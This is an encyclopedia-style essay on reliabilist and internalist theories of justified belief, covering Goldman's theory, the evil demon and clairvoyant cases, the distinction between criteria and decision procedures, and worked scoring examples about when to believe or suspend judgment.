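# External standards of justified belief and first-person procedures for deciding what to believe

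## Reliabilism and the question of what to believe

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. The best-known of these, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it generally yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its standard form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). It has been controversial ever since, largely because a person may have no way to tell whether the process they depend on is reliable.

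Justification differs from truth. A person who guesses that the universe contains an even number of stars may be right, but a lucky guess is not knowledge. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, uses this example to explain why some philosophers have made justification a condition of knowledge. Most philosophers also allow that a justified belief can be false. So something other than truth makes a belief justified, and theories of justification disagree about what it is.

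### Goldman's theory

Goldman considered several older proposals on which a belief is justified by some feature of the proposition believed, for instance that nobody could believe it and be wrong. In each of his counterexamples, the belief meets the proposed condition but has a bad cause. In one, Humperdink studies logic under a fraud, who teaches that any "or" sentence with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a sentence, whose seventh part is "I exist", and believes it because of the bogus rule. He cannot be wrong, since he must exist to believe it, and one true part makes the whole sentence true. Yet his belief is plainly unjustified because of how he came to hold it.

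If the causes of a belief affect whether it is justified, we need to know which causes justify it. Perception, memory, sound reasoning and introspection produce justified beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalization produce unjustified ones. Goldman proposed that the two groups differ because the second produces false beliefs more often. His proposal also fits the fact that justification comes in degrees. Someone who saw a mountain goat clearly from thirty yards is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it from far away, and beliefs based on distant glimpses are more often wrong.

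Goldman defines a process as a type of operation that takes mental states or sensory stimulations as inputs and produces beliefs as outputs. It has to be a type rather than a single event because only a type can have a property such as yielding truths 80% of the time, though how broadly to draw the type is a well-known difficulty. If a process that takes no other beliefs as input, such as vision, is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified. A process that works on earlier beliefs, such as inference, can produce false beliefs just because its premises are false, so it has to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true when its inputs are. The beliefs it produces are then justified if the beliefs it started from were. Goldman did not specify how reliable a process must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the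 threshold somewhere below 100% and presumably well above 50%.

These clauses do not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, or even to have a view on the matter, as Goldman stated explicitly. For example, a person who learned something years ago on excellent evidence may have since forgotten the evidence and be unable to defend the belief. On Goldman's theory the belief is still justified, because memory has preserved its original justification.

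Goldman did add one condition that takes account of part of the believer's own situation. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are inventions. Jones has every reason to trust them but keeps believing the memories. Because the memories are in fact sound, the two clauses would make his beliefs justified, which seems wrong. Goldman therefore also required that the believer have no other reliable process available whose use would have led him to drop the belief. Jones fails this condition because he could have weighed his parents' testimony and did not. The condition covers people who ignore a warning, but not people whose processes fail without one.

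### Internalism and externalism

Reliabilism is an externalist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes internalists from externalists by whether they think that, if two thinkers are exactly alike internally, the same things must be justified for both. Internalists hold that they must, and externalists deny it. Accessibilists count as internal whatever a thinker can find out by reflection, while mentalists count the thinker's mental states, whether or not reflection can reach all of them.

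Process reliabilism fails the duplicate test because reliability depends on what the world is like. Beddor gives the example of vision, which is a good guide to nearby objects here but would be a poor one in a world full of mirages. Reliabilism implies that two people with identical experiences, one in each world, would differ in what they are justified in believing, and neither could detect the difference by reflection.

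Externalists accept this to keep a firm link between justification and truth. They can also credit small children and animals with justified beliefs, which is hard to do if justification requires reflecting on one's reasons. Internalists start from the idea that a rational person has reasons for a belief and can consult them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* notes that, on this view, a person cannot cite the reliability of their own faculties as a reason, because they have no access to it. Many internalists add that justification is a matter of doing one's duty as a thinker, and that it would be strange to have a duty nobody could recognize.

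### The deceived believer and the clairvoyant

Much of the argument relies on two imaginary cases. Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer put forward the first in the early 1980s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* presents it using a counterpart of the reader. She has had every experience you have had since birth, seems to remember what you remember, and reasons exactly as you do. But a powerful demon causes all her experiences, and her beliefs about the world are nearly all false, so the processes that produce them are extremely unreliable. Most philosophers who have discussed the case still judge that she is no less justified than you are. If they are right, a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process.

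Reliabilists have responded in several ways. Some accept that the deceived believer's beliefs are unjustified but say that she is blameless for holding them. Goldman suggested in 1986 that justification depends on reliability in "normal" worlds, meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about this one. This makes the deceived believer's beliefs justified, but it also implies that clairvoyance could not justify anyone's beliefs even in a world where it worked as well as eyesight. Two years later he distinguished two kinds of justification. A strongly justified belief comes from a reliable process, and a weakly justified one comes from an unreliable process but is blamelessly held. Laurence BonJour, an internalist, objected that this still gives the deceived believer a lesser grade of justification, when the intuition was that she is at least as justified as we are.

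Beddor makes the same point by considering what the deceived victim should believe. The victim has the experience of sipping coffee. It doesn't seem right that she should believe she is not sipping coffee, or that she should suspend judgment, so in some sense she is believing as she should. This is a stronger point than the bare intuition of equal justification, because Beddor considers what the victim should do instead. Any recommendation one made to her would also have to apply to her undeceived counterpart.

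In 1980, BonJour described the reverse case, in which Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects but has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day his clairvoyance produces a true belief that the President is in New York City. Simple process reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, but BonJour argued that it is not. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he believes it for no reason. If he does not, he should notice that he has no way of knowing where the President is and give up his belief about it.

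The replies to BonJour mostly dispute the verdict or its source. Goldman came to think that people judge such cases by comparing them with a mental list of familiar good and bad processes. Clairvoyance resembles items on the bad list, even if the story stipulates that it is reliable. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, doubts that these stories describe reliable believers. Her clearest example is Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that causes accurate thoughts about the temperature. Having the thought that it is 104 degrees is a separate step from accepting it. Truetemp finds the thoughts puzzling but accepts them without checking, which is ordinarily a poor way to form beliefs. On that reading, the whole process is unreliable and reliabilism gives the intuitive answer.

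Nagel's reply may well save the theory as an account of which beliefs are justified, but it does not help Norman decide what to believe. Suppose he asks himself whether to go on believing that the President is in New York, and a friend tells him that, according to reliabilism, he may keep the belief if it came from a reliable process. A clairvoyant hunch and a random one feel the same to him, so he cannot use this rule to tell them apart.

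### Norms, and reasoners inside the world

The difficulty is easier to state once the principle is written as a norm. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity Without Cartesian Privilege*, defines a norm as a general rule about what someone is obliged or permitted to do. It has the form "one ought to do X if and only if C holds", with "may" replacing "ought to" for permissions. C, the triggering condition, is the circumstance in which the norm requires or permits the act. In the utilitarian norm "one ought to do an act if and only if it would maximize the good", C is that the act would maximize the good. An internalist might propose that one may believe something if and only if it is probable on one's evidence. A simple reliabilist norm would be that one may believe something if and only if a reliable process would be producing the belief.

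Srinivasan reports a familiar complaint about reliabilist norms, that people are not always in a position to know whether a norm's condition C holds. She quotes Jim Pryor as spelling out the internalist demand that a recipe of the form "in circumstances C, believe p" can help someone decide what to believe only if that person can tell whether C holds.

The hope that a careful enough reasoner could always check whether its methods are reliable depends on picturing the reasoner as separate from what it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this picture with a man called Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy, the paper's other character, lives inside the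 world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else, and those parts can change or fail.

Emmy is an embedded agent, which means it is a physical part of the world it reasons about, with limited computation and no outside view of itself. Demski and Garrabrant wrote with the design of AI systems in mind, but the Alignment Forum's *Embedded Agency* points out that people are embedded agents too. The reliability of such an agent's processes is a fact about the world that the agent can discover, if at all, only by using those same processes.

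### The gauge

A small example brings these pieces together. Every day a reasoner has to answer a yes-or-no question, say whether a tank is more than half full, and has only a gauge to go by. On 90% of days the gauge is sound, and its reading is right 95% of the time. On the other 10% the needle is stuck, and the reading is right half the time, as a coin toss would be. Sound days and stuck days look exactly alike. A reasoner who always believes the reading will be right on this share of days:

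0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905

That is 90.5%, a good record for a policy that needs no knowledge of the gauge's condition on any given day.

If a standard of justification counts only the state of the gauge today, the reasoner's belief is justified on sound days, when the reading has a 95% chance of being right, and unjustified on stuck days, when the chance is 50%. The reasoner does the same thing on both. This standard is stricter than Goldman's theory, which counts only operations inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, and a standard that averaged over all days would make the belief justified every time. But the same difference between days would arise without an external device if the reasoner's memory or eyesight failed on one day in ten and gave no sign of it.

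Under the norm that matches the strict standard, a reasoner would believe the reading if and only if the gauge is sound today, and otherwise suspend judgment. Anyone who could follow this norm would answer on 90% of days and be right 95% of the time when they answered. The reasoner in the example cannot follow it, because sound days and stuck days look alike to that reasoner. The reasoner can believe whatever the needle shows, believe the opposite, ignore the needle, or suspend judgment every day, but each of these policies treats stuck days and sound days the same way. If a mechanic opened the casing and reported that the gauge was stuck, the reasoner would have new evidence and the days would no longer look alike.

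Goldman noticed that we sometimes tell a person who is still undecided that he would be "justified" in believing something, and he gave a separate account of this use. A person is justified in this sense when a reliable operation is available which, applied to his present state of mind, would lead him to a belief that is justified in the ordinary way. Under the strict standard, this account divides the gauge cases as before, because reading the gauge is reliable on sound days and unreliable on stuck days. The mechanic can use the account to advise the reasoner, but the reasoner cannot use it without help.

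Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from gaps of this kind. Michael Huemer, an internalist, holds that if everything relevant seems the same to a person in two cases, that person cannot be rationally required to believe in one and withhold judgment in the other. His principle implies that the strict standard is mistaken about what the reasoner ought to do on stuck days. David Armstrong, an early externalist, answered a related complaint by observing that a good definition of an albino may be useless for finding albinos. On that view, the standard can be correct about which beliefs are justified without helping someone form them. The unsettled question is whether a standard that depends on facts the reasoner may be unable to detect can ever guide that reasoner in deciding what to believe, or whether it can only be used to evaluate beliefs from outside.

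## Standards for judging beliefs and procedures for forming them

Moral philosophers faced this question before epistemologists did, in arguments over act utilitarianism. On that view, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would do more good. Critics objected that nobody could live by it, because working out the consequences of every option takes time and information that people rarely have. Someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him is, by delaying, in effect choosing to leave him.

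Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that objections of this kind confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. A Polish version of his argument, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), includes an example he took from Richard Brandt. A Frenchman in wartime England wonders whether to save fuel, as the government has asked, and keep his room at 50°F, or to burn more and keep it at 70°F. Suppose someone tells him to burn more if and only if that would produce at least as much good as holding back. This may be correct, but he could fairly reply that he wanted to know which of the two to do. At the extreme, someone could tell him that right acts are the ones that have the property of rightness, which is true but would not help him decide. Bales concluded that the utilitarian account of rightness could be true even if calculating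 consequences were a hopeless way to find right acts. Both sides had assumed that anyone who accepts the account must also accept calculation as the method.

The distinction between standards and procedures predates Bales. Lockie (2014), in *The Regulative and the Theoretical in Epistemology*, finds one version in the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who separated the standard for judging acts from the motive for doing them, and another in Roderick Chisholm, who credited the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price. David Brink (1986) used the terms "criterion of rightness" and "decision procedure", which apply easily to belief. A criterion of justification states the conditions that make a belief justified, whether or not the believer can use it. A decision procedure is a rule that takes conditions available to a reasoner and returns a belief, a degree of confidence or suspension of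 judgment.

A criterion can even favour a procedure that makes no use of it. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, considered the worry that people who try to live by a theory such as utilitarianism become estranged from their friends and their own commitments, so that the theory defeats itself. He argued that the theory need not defeat itself in this way. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, groups Railton's view with R. M. Hare's as a kind of indirect utilitarianism, which separates the decision procedure from the criterion. On such a view, someone who acts out of affection may do more good than someone who calculates, in which case the utilitarian criterion favours not consulting it. Similarly, people who never think about reliability may have more reliable habits of belief than people who worry about it.

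### The drug case

So far, the only problem with the criterion is that it is hard to apply. Frank Jackson's 1991 example, quoted in full in Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013), shows a more serious problem. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint and can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

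Jackson gave no figures, so suppose that a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief is worth 80, and the patient's death counts as −10,000. For simplicity, treat the relief from drug A as certain. The expected values are then:

Drug A: 80

Drug B or drug C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950

Jill should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows that whichever of B and C is the cure would do more good. So if the right act is the one that would actually have the best results, she should knowingly do something that is not right.

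Adding "probably" to the criterion does not help her either. B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best drug and A has none, so a doctor who chose the drug most likely to be best would pick B or C at random. A sound procedure must consider how bad mistakes would be as well as how likely they are.

Some philosophers disagree. Fred Feldman, who discussed a case with the same structure, held that the right act is still the one that would in fact be best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists defenders of three positions, on which the most important "ought" depends respectively on the facts, the agent's evidence, and the agent's beliefs. But the dispute is mostly about which of these standards the word "right" should refer to. Feldman later added an account of subjective rightness to his theory, and nobody in the debate thinks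 Jill should choose B.

### The same case for belief

To build the counterpart for belief, we need a way of scoring attitudes. Let a true belief earn 1 point, a false belief cost 3, and suspension of judgment score 0. If a reasoner thinks a proposition has probability *p*, the expected score from believing it is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3

The expected score for believing the proposition is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.75. At even odds, believing either the proposition or its negation has an expected score of −1. Suspending judgment scores 0, so the reasoner should suspend.

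Yet suspension is never in fact the best attitude, because believing the proposition would have earned a point if it is true, and believing its negation would have earned one if it is false. The reasoner can know this while knowing nothing about the subject. Over a hundred such questions, always believing the truth would score 100, always suspending would score 0, and guessing would score about −100. "Believe whatever is true" therefore describes the ideal set of answers, but a reasoner who tries to approximate it by guessing scores lowest of the three.

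The same scoring that makes true belief the best result also makes suspension the best bet, so the advice to suspend is not a rough approximation to the ideal. Mason makes the corresponding point about Jill, against Julia Driver's suggestion that what Jill ought to do depends on what would objectively be best. Prescribing A is a compromise between the good she could do and the risk of killing her patient, rather than a way of aiming at the best drug.

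### Goldman's doxastic decision principles

Goldman brought the distinction into the debate over justification in 1980, the year after he published his reliabilist theory. He took it from Holly Smith (then writing as Holly Goldman), who had observed that people can use a moral principle either to evaluate acts or to guide their own. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, he called principles of justification "theoretical" if they state what makes a belief justified and "regulative" if a thinker can use them to decide what to believe. He offered reliabilism only as a theoretical principle.

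A familiar problem with using reliabilism to decide what to believe is that a person may not know what caused a belief or whether those causes are reliable. Reliabilism also has the wrong form for this purpose, because it applies to beliefs that someone already has and includes no instruction for a person who is still making up their mind.

The problem of form seems fixable, because Goldman's separate account of what an undecided person would be justified in believing could easily be turned into an instruction. But, as with the gauge, a person could follow the instruction only if they knew which processes were reliable.

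Goldman then described the form a regulative principle would have to take. It would be a doxastic decision principle ("doxastic" means having to do with belief), which is a function whose inputs are conditions of the thinker, such as existing beliefs, the way things look, and apparent memories. Its outputs are instructions to believe a proposition, to suspend judgment about it, or to have a particular degree of confidence in it. A complete principle would cover every attitude a person should have at a given time. In the regulative sense, a person is justified in an attitude if and only if the right principle, applied to that person's conditions at the time, prescribes it. What makes a principle right is a separate question, and Goldman's definition does not require that the person be able to identify the right principle.

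The idea of a function allows the principle "For any proposition, if it is true, believe it." Anyone who followed this principle would have a perfect record, but it is useless because nobody can tell, for every proposition, whether it is true. Goldman therefore restricted the inputs to conditions that a person "can tell" about, meaning that anyone who asks, at any time, whether the condition holds at that time will believe that it does if and only if it does. He reasoned that following a principle means carrying out its instruction when, and only when, its condition holds, which requires the ability to detect that condition.

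Besides truth and falsity, the test excludes the past causes of a belief, because people forget and misremember what went on in their own minds. Reliabilism, which makes justification depend on those causes, therefore cannot serve as a regulative theory. In the gauge example, the condition "the gauge is sound today" also fails the test, although "the needle looks as if it is past the halfway mark" may pass.

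More surprisingly, the test excludes rules based on logical implication. Epistemologists often propose rules such as "if you are justified in believing Q, and Q implies P, believe P". But Q may be a set of axioms and P a theorem that took mathematicians centuries to prove, and a person looking at both may have no idea that P follows from Q. Philosophers who model belief with probabilities commonly advise being completely certain of every logical truth, and this advice has the same problem. Neither rule mentions the outside world or the causes of anyone's beliefs, so a rule can fail Goldman's test without being externalist in the usual sense.

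A condition passes the test for a given person if that person's answers about it would always be correct. Goldman assumed that many current mental states pass, but he conceded in a note that the whole of a person's stored beliefs probably does not. The test is an odd one for an internalist to rely on because it demands reliability, and someone who wanted to check that reliability would have to use more answers of the same kind. If nothing passes, there are no decision principles in Goldman's sense. Srinivasan has charged that the distinction between guiding and merely evaluating is unprincipled.

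A looser test would allow any condition that people detect well enough for practical purposes. Usability would then be a matter of degree and would depend on who is using the rule. Mason describes a scale from instructions like putting one foot in front of the other until you reach the door to instructions like striking the correct balance between magnanimity and justice, which only the very wise could carry out. Väyrynen, in *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance*, uses normal adults as the standard. He allows us to imagine them without tiredness, bias or haste, but not with greater powers of reasoning than they have. The looser test seems closer to how people talk about advice. It counts "if it is raining, believe that the streets are wet" as a usable rule even though people occasionally make mistakes about rain.

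Goldman doubted that people can choose their beliefs, except perhaps in a limited range of cases, but he assumed for the sake of argument that they can. He added that even if people can't choose their beliefs, they can choose where to look for evidence and which hypotheses to think about, so rules of thought would still apply to those choices.

### Lockie's division of labour

Goldman thought that many epistemologists wanted both to know what kind of justification turns true belief into knowledge and to have rules for deciding what to believe, and wrongly assumed that a single notion of justification would serve for both. Lockie goes further, arguing that internalists and externalists each need the distinction between a criterion and a procedure to escape the other side's standard objection, and that much of their disagreement disappears once both accept it.

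Lockie uses "internalism" for the view that a justified thinker is one who has carried out their intellectual duties as well as they could. Externalists object that such a thinker may still be hopelessly wrong. William Alston's examples include a man who was raised to treat his tribe's traditions as authoritative and has never encountered anything to make him question them, and a person who is honest and diligent but not very bright. Internalists answer that these people have done their subjective duty by doing what they had reason to think would lead to the truth, even though they reached neither the truth nor a sound basis for finding it. This answer works, but internalists who give it can no longer claim that doing one's duty ensures any connection with the truth.

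Internalists object that a person deciding what to believe may have no way to use an externalist theory. Externalists answer that they never meant it to be used that way, and were only stating when a belief is in fact well connected to the truth. This answer meets the objection, but externalists who give it can't also claim that their theory offers guidance.

Since each side has given up what the other provides, Lockie proposes that we stop expecting one theory to provide both. He would make rationality depend only on how well people think with the resources they have, and knowledge only on how their beliefs are related to the facts. Newton, for example, was rational to believe in absolute simultaneity, the false idea that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all. Lockie is also willing to take seriously Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is simply true belief, which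 implies that a careless person who happens to be right has knowledge.

This will strike many people as wrong, a reaction Lockie attributes to the "halo effect", psychologists' term for the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others, for instance that a beautiful person is also kind. He thinks we make the same mistake when we feel that a knower must have reasoned well. He is also unpersuaded by virtue epistemologists such as Linda Zagzebski, who require both good thinking and success. They may reserve the word "virtue" for people who have both, he says, but a person can still have either one without the other.

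Lockie has shown that responsible thinking and objective success can each occur without the other, but this does not establish his account of knowledge, because knowledge could still require both. An eyesight test and a road test measure different things, and a driver must pass both to get a licence. When Lockie calls the contrary intuition a halo effect, he assumes that knowledge does not require both. Goldman's position is more cautious. He left regulative justification out of his account of knowledge, but he included reliabilist justification and did not reduce knowledge to true belief.

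The claim that internalism provides the guidance also depends heavily on how Lockie defines internalism. He agrees with Goldman that many internalist theories are too complicated for anyone to use, and that people can lack access to facts about their own minds. His own version avoids these problems by design, because it limits a thinker's duties to what that thinker is able to do. If guidance depends on usability, it would be more accurate to sort theories by something like Goldman's test than by whether they are internalist or externalist.

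### Asking for one answer

A reasoner who asks "what ought I to believe?" may feel cheated by what appear to be two answers, one about rationality and one about knowledge, when she wanted only one. Michael Zimmerman makes a similar demand for a single answer in ethics, holding that there must be some overall obligation that matters most to a conscientious person.

Jill's case suggests that the two answers seldom compete at the moment of decision. Jill could try to follow "Prescribe the best drug" only by guessing, so it does not give her an alternative to prescribing A. The two verdicts belong to people with different information. Mason points out that if a well-informed colleague told Jill "You should prescribe B!", she would not reply that this is false on the grounds that her own evidence favours A. She would ask what the colleague knows before acting, and once she had heard it, she too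 ought to prescribe B.

The mechanic's report on the gauge likewise changes the result of the reasoner's procedure. Sylvan (2012), in *From Teleology to Rationality's Insignificance (and Back)*, allows for this when he distinguishes norms that ought to guide us from mere standards of appraisal. He notes that facts about what would meet a standard of appraisal can bear indirectly on what we ought to do if further conditions hold, such as our being able to bring it about.

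So the reasoner can have a single answer at a given time, as long as she can carry out her procedure. But that condition is harder to meet than it looks. Holly Smith observed that Jackson's problem can recur with the advice to maximize expected value. In Mason's reworking of her example, Jill must choose between three treatments. The first will probably leave the patient without a foot. Of the other two, one cures and the other kills. Jill knows that a more capable doctor could work out which is which from the information she already has, but she cannot. She therefore knows that her evidence does not favour the treatment that risks the foot, yet that treatment still seems to be the one she should give.

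The case has a simple parallel for belief. With the scores used earlier, a good rule is to believe whatever one's evidence makes more than 75% probable. Suppose that a man has a page of statistics in front of him and knows that the correct calculation would give a certain hypothesis a probability of either 95% or 5%. He can't do the calculation and has no idea which result it would give. He knows that suspending judgment would break the rule, since it requires him to believe either the hypothesis or its negation. But he should still suspend judgment, for the same reason as before, because he can expect to lose a point if he guesses. A better mathematician could use the rule as a decision procedure, but for this man it is only a criterion.

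An entirely subjective rule, on which people should believe whatever they think they ought to believe, might avoid this. Mason raises a problem for the moral version of this rule, which she finds in W. D. Ross. People usually ask for advice because they don't know what they think is right, so referring them back to their own opinion is pointless. To help them, a rule needs some content that a person could get wrong, but then some people may be unable to apply it. There may be no procedure that gives everyone an answer they can use and also adds to what they already think.

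### The regress of auxiliary rules

Defenders of a criterion that is hard to apply usually supplement it with simpler rules. Utilitarians recommend keeping promises and telling the truth, on the grounds that such acts generally do good and there is often no time to calculate. A reliabilist could likewise recommend trusting one's eyes in good light and distrusting rumours that flatter one's own side. Väyrynen argues that a theory can give adequate guidance indirectly through such rules, provided that people follow them in a way that is sensitive to the rules' reliability. The rules need not cover every case and can sometimes be wrong, since people may still do better with a rough rule they apply correctly than with an exact one they constantly misapply.

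Critics of utilitarianism replied that this only postpones the difficulty. As Bales presents the argument, an agent choosing between two acts can also choose to calculate their consequences. Calculating is an act with consequences too, so she ought to consider whether to calculate, which is another act, and so on without end. A rule of thumb is supposed to stop this regress, but in any particular case the agent can either follow the rule or think the case through. If she follows the rule without considering the case, it is hard to see what justifies following it here, and if she considers the case, the regress starts again.

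For belief, the regress arises from the reasoner's grounds for the rule. She trusts her eyes in good light because she believes they are reliable then. If she needed a rule to arrive at that belief, she needed grounds for that rule too.

Bales answered that arguments like this one count at most against a method of deciding, not against a criterion of which acts are right. This protects the criterion, and would protect reliabilism in the same way, but it does not help the person who has to decide. Goldman, in a fuller answer, first noted that a decision principle is a policy, not a proposition, so adopting one is not believing something and does not require a further principle about what to believe. This removes one regress but not all of them, since choosing a policy sensibly requires beliefs about how it would work out.

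Those beliefs, he argued, must ultimately come from habits that nobody chose. Perception produces beliefs without our deciding to have them, and people and other animals expect the future to resemble the past. Anyone who has chosen a principle must have started with some beliefs that they did not get by following one, because otherwise every choice would depend on an earlier choice and nobody could have made the first.

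Goldman also described how a creature could progress from such habits to criticizing them. The creature predicts an event and sees that it does not happen. If it remembers the prediction, it can conclude that the prediction was false and that whatever produced the prediction is not entirely trustworthy. Over time it learns that some of its ways of forming beliefs go wrong more often than others, and it can adopt rules to correct for the worst of them.

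This explains how the regress stops, but it does not show that the starting habits are good, so it will not satisfy a critic who insists that each rule be justified before anyone uses it. Goldman could fairly respond that internalists have the same problem, because they too must form beliefs while they are still looking for the right principle. His account also gives reliability a practical role that it did not have in the choice of a single belief. The creature cannot consult the reliability of its methods each time it forms a belief, but it can keep a record of the mistakes it discovers and change its methods accordingly. Norman the clairvoyant, for example, can begin to learn how far to trust his hunches only if he finds out where the President was, perhaps by checking the newspapers.

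## What makes a procedure for forming beliefs the right one

Once Norman has compared enough of his hunches with the newspapers, he could adopt a policy of believing every clairvoyant hunch, only the vivid ones, or none. He could carry out any of these policies because he can tell when he has a hunch and how vivid it is. What would make one of them the right policy for him?

Goldman required that people be able to detect the conditions a procedure takes as inputs, but not that they be able to detect whether the procedure is the right one. In the gauge example, a person can read the needle without knowing whether believing it is the right policy. On the scoring used earlier, believing a gauge that is right on 90.5% of days earns an average of 0.62 points a day, compared with 0 for suspending judgment. If the needle stuck on half of all days instead of a tenth, the readings would be right on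 only 72.5% of days. Believing them would then average −0.1 points a day, so suspending judgment would be better. The reasoner would see the same kind of needle in both cases and could easily follow either policy, but the better policy depends on how often the gauge sticks, which she may not know.

### Goldman's candidates

Goldman assumed that the aim in forming beliefs is to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones, and he left open how much weight each should have. He considered some other aims and found them too easy to achieve. If we wanted only consistent beliefs, for instance, we would have no reason to gather more evidence, since a person with very little evidence can still have consistent beliefs.

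If the aim is truth, the simplest answer is that the right procedure is the one that would produce the best results, whether or not anyone knows it. Goldman accepted this externalist answer but knew that internalists would not. Suppose one rule for predicting the future from the past is the best. An internalist will say that a person who uses it by luck, with no reason to think it better than the alternatives, has not found the right rule in the sense that matters. Goldman tried to turn this objection into a definite condition.

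Goldman rejected as circular the most obvious internalist proposal, that a procedure is right if we are justified in believing that it is optimal. He thought that this expressed the internalist's idea well, but the right procedure is supposed to determine which beliefs are justified, so we can't use justified belief to pick out the right procedure. Saying that we have "grounds" for the belief doesn't help, because that is another way of saying that it is justified.

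If we drop the word "justified", a procedure is right whenever we believe it to be optimal, even if we believe this because of wishful thinking or because the procedure came to us in a dream. People also disagree about procedures, so the condition would have to apply to each person separately rather than to a collective "we". Most people have never wondered whether any complete procedure for forming beliefs is optimal, so no procedure would be right for them.

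Goldman next added the condition that reliable processes must have caused the belief that the procedure is optimal. This rules out the dream case, and it avoids circularity because we can define reliability without mentioning justification. But internalists objected to requiring actual optimality because people may be unable to tell which procedure is optimal. It can be just as hard to tell what caused a belief and whether those causes are reliable, so an internalist who accepted Goldman's condition would be giving up the original objection.

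A procedure recommends itself if someone who applied it to their present state of mind would conclude that it is optimal. This condition is not enough to identify the right procedure, because two procedures that lead to incompatible beliefs might both meet it for the same person at the same time. Goldman imagined two such procedures, one based on scientific method and the other on trust in apparent revelations.

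### Choosing from a neutral standpoint

Goldman's last candidate comes from Descartes. On this view, the right procedure is the one to choose from an internal starting point, before accepting any belief open to doubt. Goldman compared this with John Rawls's "original position", an imaginary situation in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. He let the chooser keep beliefs about her current state of mind and suspend judgment about everything else. Suspending judgment could not mean being 50% confident, because that would be an opinion about how likely things are.

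Now suppose she considers a rule for one small matter: whenever you have a certain sequence of sensations, believe that there is a doorknob in front of you. With the same scores as before, her options are:

| Policy when the sensations occur | Doorknob present | No doorknob |
|---|---:|---:|
| Believe there is a doorknob | 1 | −3 |
| Believe there is no doorknob | −3 | 1 |
| Suspend judgment | 0 | 0 |

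To find the expected score of believing in the doorknob, she needs to know how often these sensations come from real doorknobs rather than hallucinations. If they come from real doorknobs 99% of the time, the rule earns 0.96 points on average, but if they do so only 50% of the time, it loses one point on average. Any estimate of this frequency is a belief about the world, and she has set all such beliefs aside, so she has no expected scores to compare.

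Some rules of choice don't use probabilities. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of either belief is −3 and the worst outcome of suspending is 0, so she should suspend. If she applied this rule to all her beliefs, she would be a complete sceptic. The maximax rule is to choose the option whose best outcome is best. Either belief might earn 1 point and suspending can't, so she should believe something. If she applied this rule generally, she would believe as much as possible, but the rule wouldn't settle what to believe, because "there is a doorknob" and "there is no doorknob" have the same best outcome.

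Someone choosing a belief-forming procedure from a neutral standpoint could decide between maximin and maximax if she had some reason to be pessimistic or optimistic about her chances. But from that standpoint she has no reason to be either. Goldman concluded that no particular procedure is the proper one to choose from a neutral standpoint.

An internalist might let her start with some beliefs, such as that memory is generally trustworthy. Goldman asked how we would decide which ones to allow. If we allow whatever seems sensible to us, we are already relying on a standard of good belief. He made the same criticism of Chisholm, who endorsed a rule for trusting apparent perception but would presumably have refused a parallel rule for apparent telepathy. Chisholm chose his rules to fit our ordinary judgments about which beliefs are acceptable. Goldman thought this only systematizes our existing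 practice and does not show that anyone could have chosen that practice from a neutral position.

This is a strong argument against the Cartesian project, but it doesn't refute more modest kinds of internalism. Weiner (2005), in *Why Does Justification Matter?*, defends a condition similar to the one Goldman rejected as circular. On his view, a belief is justified when the person reached it by a method she would be justified in believing reliable. He admits that this is circular as a definition, so he proposes to define justification independently, using only the believer's experience and background knowledge, and then to show that justification defined this way also fits the circular formula.

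In Weiner's example, two people have the same experience of looking at a clock that reads six, but one of the clocks has stopped. Only the person with the working clock is using a reliable method, yet both may be justified. William Alston argued that reliability is the more valuable property, since a belief formed on reliable grounds is more likely to be true. Weiner replies that by this test truth would be even more valuable, and we would have no use for reliability either.

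That reply also creates a problem for Goldman's own answer. He had imagined a procedure that consists of a very long list of true propositions and an instruction to believe them all in any circumstances. It has no inputs that anyone could fail to detect, and it could produce more true beliefs, with fewer mistakes, than any method of inquiry. If good results are enough to make a procedure right, this one should be right. Goldman set the example aside as odd because the list contains no general instructions and no way of learning from experience. But to exclude it, he needs to say which procedures are eligible, presumably those that people could discover and use. Whether a procedure is right then depends on the reasoner's situation as well as on results.

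### What to do in the meantime

Goldman thought the most disturbing thing about his answer might be that the best procedure could take a lot of work to find. People need to form beliefs while they look for it, and they need some way of looking, so telling them to use whichever procedure is in fact optimal doesn't help them.

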